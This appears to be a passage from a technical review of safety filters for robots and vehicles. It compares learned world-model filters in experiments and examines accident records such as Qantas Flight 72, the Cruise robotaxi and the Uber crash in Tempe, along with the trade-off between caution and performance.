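The hardware test used a real arm that had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Cao and Bansal replayed 120 recorded action sequences with each of four filters, 480 runs in total. Half of the recordings had originally ended with the tomato outside the bin, and a filter "rescued" such a run if it prevented this. There were three conditions:

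- **Familiar throws.** All four filters rescued a significant number of runs.
- **A sudden jerk of the dustpan.** UNISafe and Cao and Bansal's filter still rescued many. The plain filter and ACoFi, the filter with an adaptive threshold that Huriot and colleagues proposed, rescued few.
- **Images ten steps old**, a delay of about two-thirds of a second. Cao and Bansal's filter rescued twice as many runs as the next best.

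The old images looked like ordinary training images, which is probably why UNISafe underreacted to them. The stalling seen in simulation did not occur in the replays, because a recorded action sequence does not change in response to the filter.

A filter that relies on prediction errors can respond to a change only after those errors appear. If the cart's rails freeze while it is coasting, the model's predictions stay accurate until the cart brakes, and by then it may be too close to the wall. Cao and Bansal's filter reduces this risk at the start of a run, when it has recorded few errors, by assuming the largest error it allows for. Its search for the worst case also makes it slower, with each decision taking about 40 milliseconds on the real arm, compared with about 18 for the other filters.

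Ensemble disagreement becomes even less informative over long predictions. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied the type of world model used in Dreamer, a method that trains controllers on experience generated by the model. They trained the model five times on each of four simulated tasks, such as making a two-legged figure run. For each trained model, they picked the ten starting states with the least ensemble disagreement and the ten with the most. From each state, they used the model to predict 50 steps ahead, then ran the same actions in the simulator.

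The error in the predicted body positions grew over time from both familiar and unfamiliar starts, but disagreement did not. It stayed low from familiar starts, and from unfamiliar ones it began high but quickly fell to the same low level. The model also systematically predicted higher rewards than the simulator gave.

Berger and colleagues suggest that predictions drift towards parts of the latent space with plenty of training data, where the networks' predictions agree whether or not the real system is there. The car that jumped out of the forbidden area fits this explanation. Their evidence for the drift is a set of two-dimensional plots, which they present as observations rather than a definitive finding. The growing gap between error and disagreement is better supported, since they measured it across all four tasks.

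They did not test a safety filter, and UNISafe is partly protected against this effect. Its reachability equation keeps the worst margin along a predicted path, so a burst of disagreement on the first step still counts as a failure after the disagreement fades. This does not help with a path that starts near the training data and gradually departs from reality, because such a path produces no initial burst.

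### Safety values checked against themselves

A learned safety value can be wrong in the same way as the world model it came from. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, a 2026 paper on robust steering with world models, notes that existing methods mostly rely on one nominal model both to build the safety controller and to choose actions during operation. If that model is optimistic, its errors affect both the controller and the choice of actions.

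ACoFi is designed to detect such errors during operation. It computes a learned safety value for the chosen action before each step, updates that value after the next observation, and records any shortfall. Large shortfalls raise the safety value required of the task controller's next action, so the filter switches to the fallback controller sooner.

ACoFi worked better than a fixed threshold in Huriot and colleagues' own tests. A simulated car had to drive past two obstacles to reach a goal five times, which took about 600 steps. Under the training conditions, the average number of steps with too low a safety value was 15.0 without a filter, 1.2 with a fixed threshold and zero with ACoFi. When the speed and steering varied at random, the averages were 17.8, 3.4 and 2.4.

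In a harder simulation with movable obstacles, each run lasted 1,000 steps. The number of steps where the value was too low fell from 287 without a filter to 140 with a fixed-threshold filter, and to between 20 and 54 with ACoFi, depending on its target error rate. Both filters also reduced the number of goals the car reached per run, from 5.9 to about one.

These figures count low values of the learned safety function, not collisions, so, like ACoFi's guarantee, they miss any dangerous state that the function rates as safer than it is. However, Huriot and colleagues trained the function on true distances to the nearest obstacle, which are a more reliable basis than labelled images.

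In Cao and Bansal's slippery zone, ACoFi's recorded shortfall stayed at zero for several steps after the car sped up, because the updated value was at least as high as the earlier one. The filter therefore did not become more cautious, and the car crashed. Huriot and colleagues had argued that errors in the learned value can be assumed to follow changes in real safety, but in this case they did not. Huriot and colleagues also tested a different kind of disturbance, varying the speed around its training average, whereas the slippery zone always made the car faster.

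In the cart example, a value can pass this check and still be wrong. Suppose the world model was trained on faulty data and predicts braking at 8 m/s², when the real brakes achieve only 2 m/s². The learned safety value is then 10 − p − v²/16. Starting at 5 m and 4 m/s, the cart coasts for half a second. The predicted value of the next state and the value computed from the next observation are both 2, so the shortfall is zero. But the cart is now at 7 m and needs 4 m to stop, with only 3 m left.

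Coasting tests only the model's prediction about coasting, so it does not reveal the error about braking, which the cart has not tried. Cao and Bansal's filter could miss the error for the same reason, once a run of accurate predictions had made the filter less conservative. Comparing predictions with observations is still the better check because it does not depend on the learned value, but it covers only the actions the robot has taken.

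A latent safety filter cannot distinguish states that its encoder maps to the same latent state. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that if a safe and an unsafe state are merged this way, a filter calibrated to accept very few failures will refuse both. The paper compares three ways of adding safety labels: training a classifier on top of a finished world model, including the labels in the world model's own training, and training a separate encoder on the labels alone. The separate encoder confused safe and unsafe states least often, and its filter refused the fewest safe actions and reached the most goals.

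### Filters that push robots into unfamiliar states

A filter can also cause the shift. When it changes an action, the robot goes somewhere the task controller would not have taken it, and the controller may have no training data for that situation. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured this on a real robot arm in *Intervention-Robust VLA*. Their task controllers were two *vision-language-action models*, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The arm had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer, with an obstacle always on the direct path.

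The filter in this experiment was not learned. It located the obstacle with a depth camera, drew an ellipsoid around it and another around the gripper, and used a control barrier function to keep the two apart. This makes the test useful, because the filter did its job and any loss came from the task controller. The robot hit the obstacle in all 80 runs without the filter and in none of the 240 runs with it. Each figure below is the share of 20 runs in which the robot completed the task, whether or not it hit something on the way:

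| Task and model | No filter, ordinary demonstrations | Filter, ordinary demonstrations | Filter, varied paths | Filter, paths around obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponge, π0.5 | 30% | 5% | 65% | 75% |
| Sponge, GR00T | 35% | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| Drawer, π0.5 | 45% | 5% | 75% | 90% |
| Drawer, GR00T | 70% | 40% | 70% | 90% |

With ordinary demonstrations, the filter lowered the completion rate in three of the four cases, and π0.5 almost stopped completing tasks. Huang and colleagues remedied this by demonstrating more than one way of doing the task. They kept the number of demonstrations the same but let the demonstrator take curved or offset paths, or go around obstacles on different sides. The curved and offset paths helped even though those demonstrations contained no obstacles.

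π0.5 still needed the filter after training on better demonstrations. On the sponge task without a filter, it avoided collisions in 80% of runs after training on varied paths and in 65% after training on paths around obstacles. With unfamiliar obstacles, these rates fell to 50% and 35%.

The task controller's actions can also be unfamiliar to a learned filter. To measure the effect, Nakamura and colleagues trained one version of LatentCBF only on runs of the fallback controller. When the arm attempted a fixed, unsafe lift of the open bag of sweets, this version allowed erratic movements, and the arm spilled sweets in 20% of trials. The version also trained on runs of a task controller had fewer spills.

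Even that version sometimes left the task controller in unfamiliar states. In the main bag-lifting test, all of its stalls came from one of the three starting positions, where the robot failed to lift the bag in 60% of runs. The stalls were safe, but an average over the three positions does not show how much the filter's usefulness depended on where the arm began.

### A filter with a proof on unfamiliar maps

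Another remedy is to train the task controller with the filter switched on, so that it learns from the states the filter produces. In *SAFTER*, Cinun and Hu (2026) did this for a four-legged robot that had to walk between obstacles to a goal. Their filter is a backup CBF computed from laser scans. It checks whether the robot could slow to a stop without hitting any scanned point, at 20 moments over the next four seconds. If not, a formula gives the smallest sufficient correction.

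During training, the controller's updates also took into account how the filter would change each action. To see whether this mattered, Cinun and Hu trained another controller with the same filter but updated it as if the filter left every action unchanged. They tested the controllers in simulation on three maps that differed increasingly from the training maps, with 500 runs per map. The table gives the share of runs that reached the goal:

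| Map | SAFTER | Same filter, corrections ignored in the updates | Trained and run without a filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| More obstacles in similar rows | 98.8% | 89.8% | 34.2% |
| Narrower passages | 88.6% | 41.6% | 20.8% |
| New obstacle shapes and tighter gaps | 61.4% | 6.2% | 17.4% |

No run in the table timed out, so every failed run ended in a collision, a fall or contact with the boundary wall. On the hardest map, SAFTER failed in 38.6% of runs. The same filter with the other controller failed in 93.8%, a higher rate than with no filter.

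These results are hard to reconcile with the theory that a safety filter protects the machine whatever the controller proposes, unless the runs fell outside the conditions of the filter's theorem. Cinun and Hu state that the theorem applies to a simplified robot with a position, a heading and commanded speeds, under a filter that acts continuously. It covers the backup path only at the 20 sampled moments. It does not account for the delay between commands, which the real system updates ten times a second, for changes in what the scanner can see, or for differences between the simplified robot and the legged one. It also assumes that the robot starts in the certified set and that a sufficient correction always exists.

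With SAFTER, the real robot succeeded in 73.3% of 30 trials on one map and 76.7% of 30 on another, compared with 63.3% and 16.7% for the best competing methods. This is a clear improvement, but the success rates are far lower than a reader might expect from a theorem that uses the word "safe". The tests used stationary obstacles, and Cinun and Hu leave moving obstacles and uneven ground to future work.

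### Shifts chosen by filter builders

Apart from *Biased Dreams*, most of these experiments come from laboratories testing their own methods, and the results depend heavily on who designed the test. UNISafe achieved the best balance of safety and success in Seo and colleagues' block test but stalled in Cao and Bansal's vase test. ACoFi beat a fixed threshold in Huriot and colleagues' simulations but missed the slippery zone. The conflicting results could both be correct, because random changes in speed and a constant increase in speed test a filter differently, and each group chose a disturbance that its method could detect.

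The range of tasks is also narrow. Seo et al., Huriot et al., Cao and Bansal, and Nakamura et al. all used a simulated car that steers around simple shapes. Most of the manipulation tests used the same make of robot arm. Many of the hardware comparisons used 20 runs per condition, and even no failures in 20 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14%.

The experiments are better evidence of what causes accidents than of how often they happen. One crash in which the disagreement score stayed flat is enough to show that low disagreement does not mean the model is accurate. An accident rate would also depend on how often floors turn slippery or cameras lag in ordinary use, and researchers cannot measure that by introducing the disturbances on purpose.

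## The record of safety filters in aircraft and cars

Most safety filters in service in aircraft and cars use hand-built models, so their records show what filters can achieve, and what still goes wrong, when the dynamics are well known. Each filter needs an accurate estimate of the current state, a model that predicts well enough, a set of states that is in fact safe, and a fallback controller that works from wherever it takes over. The Qantas airliner that pitched down in 2008 and the Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian in 2023 both acted on incorrect information about their situation, rather than on a faulty dynamics model.

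### Ground collision avoidance on the F-16

In 2014 the US Air Force began fitting its F-16 fighters with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). It is meant to prevent crashes in which a working aircraft hits the ground because the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or overloaded. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* cites Air Force statistics in which such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

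The system works much like model predictive shielding with a single backup manoeuvre:

1. It uses navigation data and a model of the aircraft's performance to predict the flight path.
2. It builds a profile of the ground ahead from a terrain map stored on board.
3. According to Edwards Air Force Base, where the Air Force tests the system, recovery starts at the instant the predicted path touches that profile.
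4. The autopilot rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. The pilot can override it, and regains control once the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

The height an aircraft needs to recover corresponds to the cart's stopping distance. Suppose an aircraft diving at 30° and 250 m/s pulls up, with about 4 g of the pull bending the flight path and the rest offsetting gravity. At constant speed, it follows an arc with a radius of about 1.6 km and loses about 210 m before it levels off. If it needs a second to roll upright first, it loses another 125 m. Over flat ground, the system could leave the pilot in control down to about 335 m, plus a margin for errors.

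A safety filter can wait longer before intervening if the aircraft is more agile or has more than one possible escape maneuver. The FAA VAIL project's *GCAS details* describes openGCAS, a ground collision avoidance system that constantly calculates a straight pull-up and a climbing turn to each side. The turns help aircraft that climb poorly, which may be able to turn away from a steep mountainside they could not climb over.

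The engineers ranked doing no harm first, not interfering with the pilot second, and preventing collisions third. A sudden 5 g pull is dangerous, and fighter pilots often have good reason to fly low. The system therefore waits until the last moment and then manoeuvres hard.

In December 2026 Tal Galaor, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, said that Auto GCAS had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Lockheed Martin's web page gives the same figures but still describes 2020 as the future, so the count may be out of date. The Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped develop the system, lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 pilot deaths from collisions with the ground.

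All four conditions are unusually favourable here. The ground does not move, engineers know the F-16's performance well, and the same recovery manoeuvre works in most situations. However, the protection only covers aircraft in controlled flight, so it doesn't help if the aircraft can't carry out the manoeuvre.

### Collision avoidance between aircraft

Another aircraft is harder to predict than the ground, so ACAS X, the successor to the TCAS collision-avoidance system on airliners, uses a probabilistic model of how both aircraft may move. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sponsored its development, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory did much of the early work.

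In the version for large aircraft, the basic model has five state variables: the difference in height, the two vertical speeds, the time until the aircraft are close horizontally, and the instruction already given to the pilot. A computer works backwards from the moment of closest approach to find the expected cost of each possible instruction in each state, and stores the results in a table. In flight, the system averages these costs over the states that are consistent with its noisy sensor data. It then issues the instruction with the lowest average cost, such as "climb", which the pilot normally carries out.

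The table resembles a reachability grid, but it represents safety through penalties instead of a safe set. A near-collision has a very large penalty and an alert a small one. A hard constraint would be difficult to impose because the other pilot might do almost anything. The averaging protects against ordinary sensor noise, but a fault outside the assumed noise can still produce the wrong instruction.

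The FAA began flight tests of ACAS X in 2013, and RTCA, a US aviation standards body, published a standard for the airliner version in 2018. In simulated encounters based on radar recordings, ACAS X had a lower collision risk than TCAS and gave fewer alerts. But in 2015 Jean-Baptiste Jeannin, André Platzer and colleagues mathematically proved conditions under which an instruction is safe, then found cases where the then-current version of ACAS X violated them. Most of the public evidence for ACAS X comes from such tests and analyses, so it is weaker evidence of performance in service than the F-16 record.

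### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, the flight computers of an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth suddenly pushed its nose down at 37,000 feet. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) found that the computers were responding to a danger that did not exist. According to the ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously.

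The computers protect the aircraft against a stall, in which the wings lose lift because the *angle of attack* (their angle to the oncoming air) is too high. Three units supplied this angle. For most measurements, the computers used the middle of three values, which one faulty unit cannot distort much. For the angle of attack, they averaged the values from the first two units, because the second and third sensors were close together on the right side of the fuselage and a sideslip could make both wrong in the same way.

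The third value served as a check:

- If either of the first two values was too far from the middle value, the computers used the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
- If a value stayed too far off for more than one second, they rejected that unit for the rest of the flight.
- When the 1.2 seconds were over, they accepted the next average without comparing the three values again.

On Flight 72, the first unit began producing brief false values, or spikes. One spike started the 1.2-second period but ended too soon for the computers to reject the unit. Another spike was present when the period ended. The false value was 50.6° and the true one was 2.3°, so the computers calculated an angle of about 26°. Stall protection then moved the elevators, the control surfaces on the tail, 4° nose-down. A second mechanism, which counters a tendency to pitch up at high speed, added 6°.

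For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots' sidesticks had no effect on the aircraft's pitch. The aircraft lost 690 feet, and almost everyone not wearing a seatbelt hit the ceiling. A second, weaker pitch-down followed less than three minutes later.

The state estimate had failed, but the model correctly predicted that lowering the nose would reduce the angle of attack, and the same response would have been appropriate in a real stall. An error large enough to push the calculated angle above 30° would have done less harm, because the computers switch off stall protection beyond that point.

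Other limits on the system's authority made the accident less dangerous. Below 500 feet, stall protection needs two seconds of high readings, but the computers reject a faulty unit after one second. The second mechanism works only at high speed with the flaps and landing gear retracted. The ATSB therefore thought it very unlikely that the flaw could have caused the loss of an aircraft.

Airbus had introduced the flaw in 1991 or 1992 while correcting a different problem found in flight tests. It did not find the flaw in its reviews and simulations, and neither Airbus nor the maker of the units had seen repeated spikes of this kind before. The ATSB lists several checks that could have prevented the accident or reduced its effects, such as limiting how fast each reading may change or comparing the angle of attack with the aircraft's pitch. It also notes that every added check adds complexity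 and may introduce new errors. Airbus later redesigned the algorithm.

### The Cruise robotaxi

In the Cruise accident, an incorrect state estimate led the car to choose the wrong fallback. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, commissioned a technical analysis from the engineering firm Exponent and a legal review from the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Koopman (2024) analyzes the accident using both reports.

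On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. Exponent found that the robotaxi had correctly detected and tracked the woman and the other car beforehand, according to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. According to Fortune (2024), the system then classified the crash as a side impact and began to pull over with her pinned underneath. It dragged her 20 feet (about 6 metres). She survived with severe injuries.

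Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors that Exponent identified. The system failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about the car's own position. Nothing in these findings suggests that the system mispredicted how the car would move.

Pulling over makes sense after a minor side impact, because a car standing in traffic may cause another crash, but the car should stay still if a person is under it. Neither fallback is safe after every collision, so the car had to identify what it had hit before selecting one. The choice is simpler for the cart, because braking is always a right way to avoid the wall.

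Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles in November 2023. According to the recall notice, as quoted by the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, a car may try to pull over "instead of remaining stationary" after a collision.

### The standard for run-time assurance

Aviation engineers call this kind of protection *run-time assurance*. Its main published standard is F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*. The standards organisation ASTM International first issued it in 2017 and lists the 2021 revision as the active edition. It was written mainly for drones, and lets a designer use a component that has not gone through normal aviation certification, such as a neural network, if certified components surround it.

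The design in F3269 follows the Simplex architecture, with a monitor, a switch and a fallback controller, which the standard calls the *recovery function*. The standard adds an *input manager*, which checks incoming data for impossible values and inconsistencies between measurements. It uses ground collision avoidance as an example, with the pilot as the "unassured function".

Designers must also work out the system's *coverage*, the set of conditions in which some monitor can detect the problem and some recovery function can deal with it. If the cart's speed sensor is reliable up to 6 m/s and its brakes have been proved only on dry rails, the coverage is dry rails at up to 6 m/s. The standard forbids using the system outside its coverage. Designers must also account for every delay between the sensor reading and the end of the recovery.

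These requirements address the weaknesses behind both accidents, but meeting them still takes foresight. F3269 does not specify which consistency checks a particular aircraft needs, and the A330 already had checks that caught nearly every kind of bad reading. Cruise's engineers would have had to anticipate that their recovery function must handle a pedestrian under the car.

Learned filters would also be hard to certify. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain in *ASTM F3269* that the monitor and the recovery function need the same level of assurance that the untrusted component would have needed on its own. This is practical if they are much simpler than that component. In a latent safety filter, however, both are neural networks, so they would raise the certification problem that the standard is meant to avoid.

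No filter with learned dynamics appears to have a public operating record comparable to that of Auto GCAS. F3269 includes examples with a machine-learning autopilot and neural-network flight control, but in those examples the filter protects against the learned component. Ryan (2026), in *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*, reports that an AI system guided a modified F-16 into position to intercept another jet, but this tested a controller rather than a safety filter.

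### What operating records leave out

An operating record has no control group, so it is hard to separate a safety filter's effect from changes in training, missions and aircraft over the years. The FAA VAIL project reports that Auto GCAS has cut the F-16's death rate from flying into terrain to zero, but the numbers are small. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that two F-16 pilots died in such crashes in the last two months of 2014, as the Air Force was starting to install the system, and that the system saved two other pilots within four months of its introduction.

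Individual cases can be more convincing than the death rate. Popular Science describes two pilots who passed out over Nevada about six months apart and would almost certainly have died without the system. Other cases are less clear, such as a recovery that Lockheed Martin shows on video. The student pilot regained consciousness during the manoeuvre and pulled harder, so it is impossible to know whether the pilot would have woken in time without the system.

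Even a very long record is weak evidence of how often rare failures occur. The A330 and its sister model, the A340, had flown more than 28 million hours with one accident of the Qantas type. The ATSB put the rate at less than 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, within the certification limit of 10⁻⁷ for an event of that severity. But one event in 28 million hours is also statistically compatible with a true rate of about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷, above the limit.

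Near misses would provide more data, but many are never made public. In September 2006, more than two years before the accident, the same unit on the same Qantas aircraft produced the same kind of spikes. They caused false stall warnings for half an hour but no reported change in the flight path, and the unit was still on the aircraft in 2008. The ATSB counts only three known cases of such spikes in 128 million hours of use. Successful interventions can also take years to become public. EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* reports that the US Air Force eventually released details of a 2020 recovery over Alaska, and that three F-22s have been saved in addition to the 12 F-16s.

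Companies may also withhold what they know. After the Cruise accident, the company's leaders and more than 100 employees knew by the next morning that the car had dragged the woman, according to Luu's notes on the Quinn Emanuel report. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. Cruise acknowledges that one of the stated reasons was its failure to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the accident.

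A safety record applies to the software that produced it. Airbus has since replaced the algorithm that accumulated the 28 million hours. A filter that keeps learning in service would change far more often, and each change would make its earlier hours weaker evidence of how it will behave.

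## How caution costs performance and leads to relaxed constraints

Every practical safety filter blocks some harmless actions, which slows work, reduces output or leaves a task unfinished. The people affected have a reason to loosen the filter. Uber's engineers delayed emergency braking in their test cars because they worried about false alarms, and in 2018 one of the cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. But engineers have also made filters less cautious without giving up safety, by collecting better data or computing larger safe sets.

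### Measuring conservatism

The most direct measure of a filter's caution is the share of the largest safe set that it forbids. For the cart, the largest safe set is p + v²/4 ≤ 10. A filter based on the barrier function built from a chain of derivatives allows only v ≤ 0.45(10 − p), which excludes 47% of that set by area. Engineers can rarely calculate this share for a real robot, because they would need to know the largest safe set.

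The intervention rate is easier to record, but it also depends on the controller. Even a perfect filter intervenes constantly if the controller keeps driving the cart at the wall, and a very restrictive filter may never intervene if the cart moves slowly. The rate is useful for comparing filters that run with the same controller on the same task. In one such comparison, UNISafe intervened on 38% of steps and a plain latent filter on 7%.

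When a system is too cautious, users are most likely to notice the tasks it leaves unfinished. Hsu and colleagues recall the "freezing robot" problem from early work on robots that move among people. They also recall prototype self-driving cars that took the off-ramp because they could not find a safe way to merge onto a moderately busy highway.

A filter that forbids fewer safe states can still hurt task performance more. If the cart's filter keeps 1.2 m of track in reserve, it forbids only 17% of the safe states, but the cart can never reach its loading point at 9 m. The filter that forbids 47% of the safe states lets the cart reach that point, though slowly.

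### Why worst-case margins grow

A worst-case margin has to cover every error within the assumed bound, so it grows as errors build up over the planning horizon. It grows faster if the dynamics amplify errors. Suppose each step multiplies the existing error by 1.2 and adds at most 1 cm. After 20 steps the margin must be 1.9 m, compared with 20 cm without the amplification. The feedback rule in tube MPC can limit this growth.

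The margin also grows with the number of uncertain quantities. Suppose 16 of them, such as the load, the slope and the brake temperature, can each change the cart's stopping distance by half a metre in either direction. The worst case adds 8 m, which leaves 2 m of a 10 m track. If the errors are independent and each is equally likely to shorten or lengthen the stop, all 16 will lengthen it in only one stop in 65,536. The standard deviation of the total is 2 m, because independent errors partly cancel. The worst case grows in proportion to the number of quantities, while the typical error grows with the square root of that number.

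### Ranked and softened constraints in industry

This problem arose in chemical plants long before it arose in robotics. Qin and Badgwell (2003), in *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology*, note that the most profitable operating point of a process unit often lies where several constraints meet. The controller must therefore keep the plant as close to its limits as possible without crossing them, and any extra margin costs money.

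In 1983, engineers at Shell described a version of MPC with hard limits on the plant's inputs, such as valve positions, and its outputs, such as temperatures. A disturbance could leave the optimiser without a solution, and there was no clear way to recover. Softening the constraints guaranteed a solution, but Qin and Badgwell object that the controller would then violate all of them to some extent.

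Their objection applies best to quadratic penalties. Suppose a reactor must stay below 100 °C for safety, but after a disturbance the product meets its specification only above 103 °C. With equal quadratic penalties, the optimiser chooses 101.5 °C, which violates both limits. With weights of 9 to 1 in favour of safety, it chooses 100.3 °C, which is still unsafe. A linear penalty with the same weights would hold the reactor at 100 °C, but the designer would still have to find weights that give the right priorities in every situation.

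Later industrial controllers ranked their hard constraints and dropped the less important ones when they could not meet them all. In the reactor example, such a controller would stay at 100 °C and accept a product outside its specification. Ranking also helps when a valve jams or a sensor fails, because the controller may then have more variables to control than working valves. *Model-Predictive Control in Practice*, Badgwell and Qin's later account of refinery and chemical applications, presents the basic algorithm as a sequence of three optimisation problems.

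Ranking the constraints lets the optimiser return a plan from any state, but that plan is no longer guaranteed to be safe. The original proof can still cover the top-ranked constraints if they have a suitable terminal set of their own, but it doesn't cover the constraints below them. Without such a set, the agent can violate even the top constraint, as it did with TierCEM when it had too little room to stop.

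Of the commercial products in Qin and Badgwell's survey, only Honeywell's RMPCT automatically chose its settings for the worst case within the user's estimate of model uncertainty. With the others, engineers varied the model in simulations to see whether the controller still worked, but Qin and Badgwell warn that such tests usually cannot cover every scenario.

Softening a constraint may also require a new margin. In *Model Predictive Control of a Granulation System Using Soft Output Constraints*, Gatzke and Doyle found that the soft limits had to be much tighter than the real ones to control the process effectively.

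### Slack in barrier filters

A barrier filter can also run out of permitted actions, for instance when two barrier conditions conflict or the brakes are too weak. Designers often add a slack variable ξ ≥ 0 to the condition and a penalty on ξ to the objective:

dh/dt ≥ −ch − ξ

The filter can then always return an action. If ξ never exceeds a known limit ξ_max, the machine stays in the larger set h ≥ −ξ_max/c, because at the edge of that set the condition no longer allows h to fall. With c = 1 and a slack limit of 0.2 m/s, the cart stops at most 20 cm beyond the wall. A designer who knows the limit in advance can move the barrier back by 20 cm and recover the original guarantee. Usually, however, the optimiser chooses ξ during operation without a limit, so the theorem no longer bounds how far the machine may go.

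### Chance constraints

A *chance constraint* allows violations with a stated probability δ. For the cart with 16 uncertain quantities, a margin of 4 m instead of 8 m is enough for about 99% of stops. The other 1% overrun the wall even if the model is exactly right. Over 100 independent stops, the chance of at least one overrun is about 66%.

Unlike the 8 m margin, the 4 m margin also depends on the errors being independent. If cold weather weakens the brakes, ices the rails and thickens the grease at the same time, the errors no longer cancel and the smaller margin may fail far more than 1% of the time.

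Hsu and colleagues consider chance constraints appropriate where uncertainty is high and the stakes are limited, as with a robot vacuum cleaner. They are more sceptical about self-driving cars, because a car can meet its overall safety target and still fail every time in some rare situation, such as when a pedestrian crosses a fast road at night away from a crosswalk.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

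On 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo XC90 hit a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. Uber's automated driving system was in control, with a human operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash and reported its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

Uber's system classed a situation as an emergency if preventing a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. When it detected an emergency, it began *action suppression*, a one-second period without emergency braking. During this second, the system checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. The system did not alert the operator when the period began. Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced the delay because false alarms could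 cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.

If the hazard remained after the second, the system would brake up to its limits, but only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, even if braking hard would make the impact less severe.

The car's records show how the system used up its time:

| Seconds before impact | Speed | Events |
|---|---|---|
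| 5.6 | 44 mph | Radar detects the woman, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | 45 mph | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | The system classifies her as a bicycle and predicts that she will stay out of the car's path |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | The classification returns to "other", and the system plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | The system predicts a collision, can no longer steer around her and starts action suppression |
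| 0.2 | 41 mph | Suppression ends, and the system sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | The operator takes the steering wheel |

Each time the system changed its classification of the woman, it discarded the record of her earlier movement and restarted its prediction. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because it was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

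The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of the delay's effect. When suppression began, the car was about 22 m from the woman. Immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have cut the impact speed to about 18 mph. But the jerk limit of 5 m/s³ meant the brakes needed more than a second to reach full strength, so even without suppression the car would have hit her at roughly 30 to 35 mph. The prediction failure mattered more, because if the system had predicted her path correctly 2.6 seconds before impact, it could have stopped about 8 m short of her without exceeding the deceleration or jerk limit.

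The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which was inactive whenever Uber's system was driving. The stated reason was possible conflict between the two systems, not false alarms. Their radars used the same frequencies and could have misread each other's signals, and the brake module had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

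With both kinds of emergency braking unavailable, the operator had to brake in an emergency. The operator looked down towards the centre console, where there was a mobile phone, for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor safety risk assessment and poor supervision of operators as contributing factors. It also found that the braking design and the loss of Volvo's system had increased the risk of testing on public roads.

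A designer can account for a delay like Uber's in the safe set, but this makes the filter more cautious. If the cart's filter waits one second before braking, the safe set shrinks from p + v²/4 ≤ 10 to p + v + v²/4 ≤ 10, and the highest safe speed 10 m from the wall falls from 6.3 to 4.6 m/s. The filter has to react to hazards earlier, when predictions are less certain, which may cause more of the false alarms that the delay was meant to prevent. Uber's system added the delay without triggering earlier to compensate.

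After the crash, Uber changed the system to keep an object's movement history when its classification changes, and to brake up to its limit even when it cannot avoid a collision. Uber also resolved the incompatibility that had kept Volvo's emergency braking from being available during automated driving.

### The cost of braking for nothing

Uber's concern about false alarms was reasonable, since a car that brakes without cause can be hit from behind. In April 2024 NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, expanded an investigation of false emergency braking in Honda CR-Vs and Accords. It had received 1,294 complaints and, from all sources, counted 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that may be related. Honda suggested that some customers had not understood the system's limits. In January 2025 NHTSA also expanded a separate investigation of the Honda Insight and Passport, listing 106 complaints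 and three crashes.

Tesla's case was less serious. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) covers 695,000 cars that sometimes slowed by 10 to 20 mph while cruise control or Autopilot was on, separately from their emergency braking. The agency received 1,182 complaints but identified no collisions, and it closed the investigation on 29 June 2026 without requiring any action. Complaints had fallen to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025. Tesla had released software updates to address the problem in early 2022, but media coverage also affected how many people complained, so the decline does not show how well the updates worked.

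The US rule on automatic emergency braking also includes tests for false braking. NHTSA issued the rule in 2024 under an act of Congress, and it requires the technology in all new passenger vehicles. A court challenge has been on hold since February 2025, according to Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for major carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031, mainly because current systems still struggle at high speed and in low light (*Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). It also asked for data on false braking and its risks. A road-safety group quoted by Perez (2026) in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* called the delay unnecessary and dangerous.

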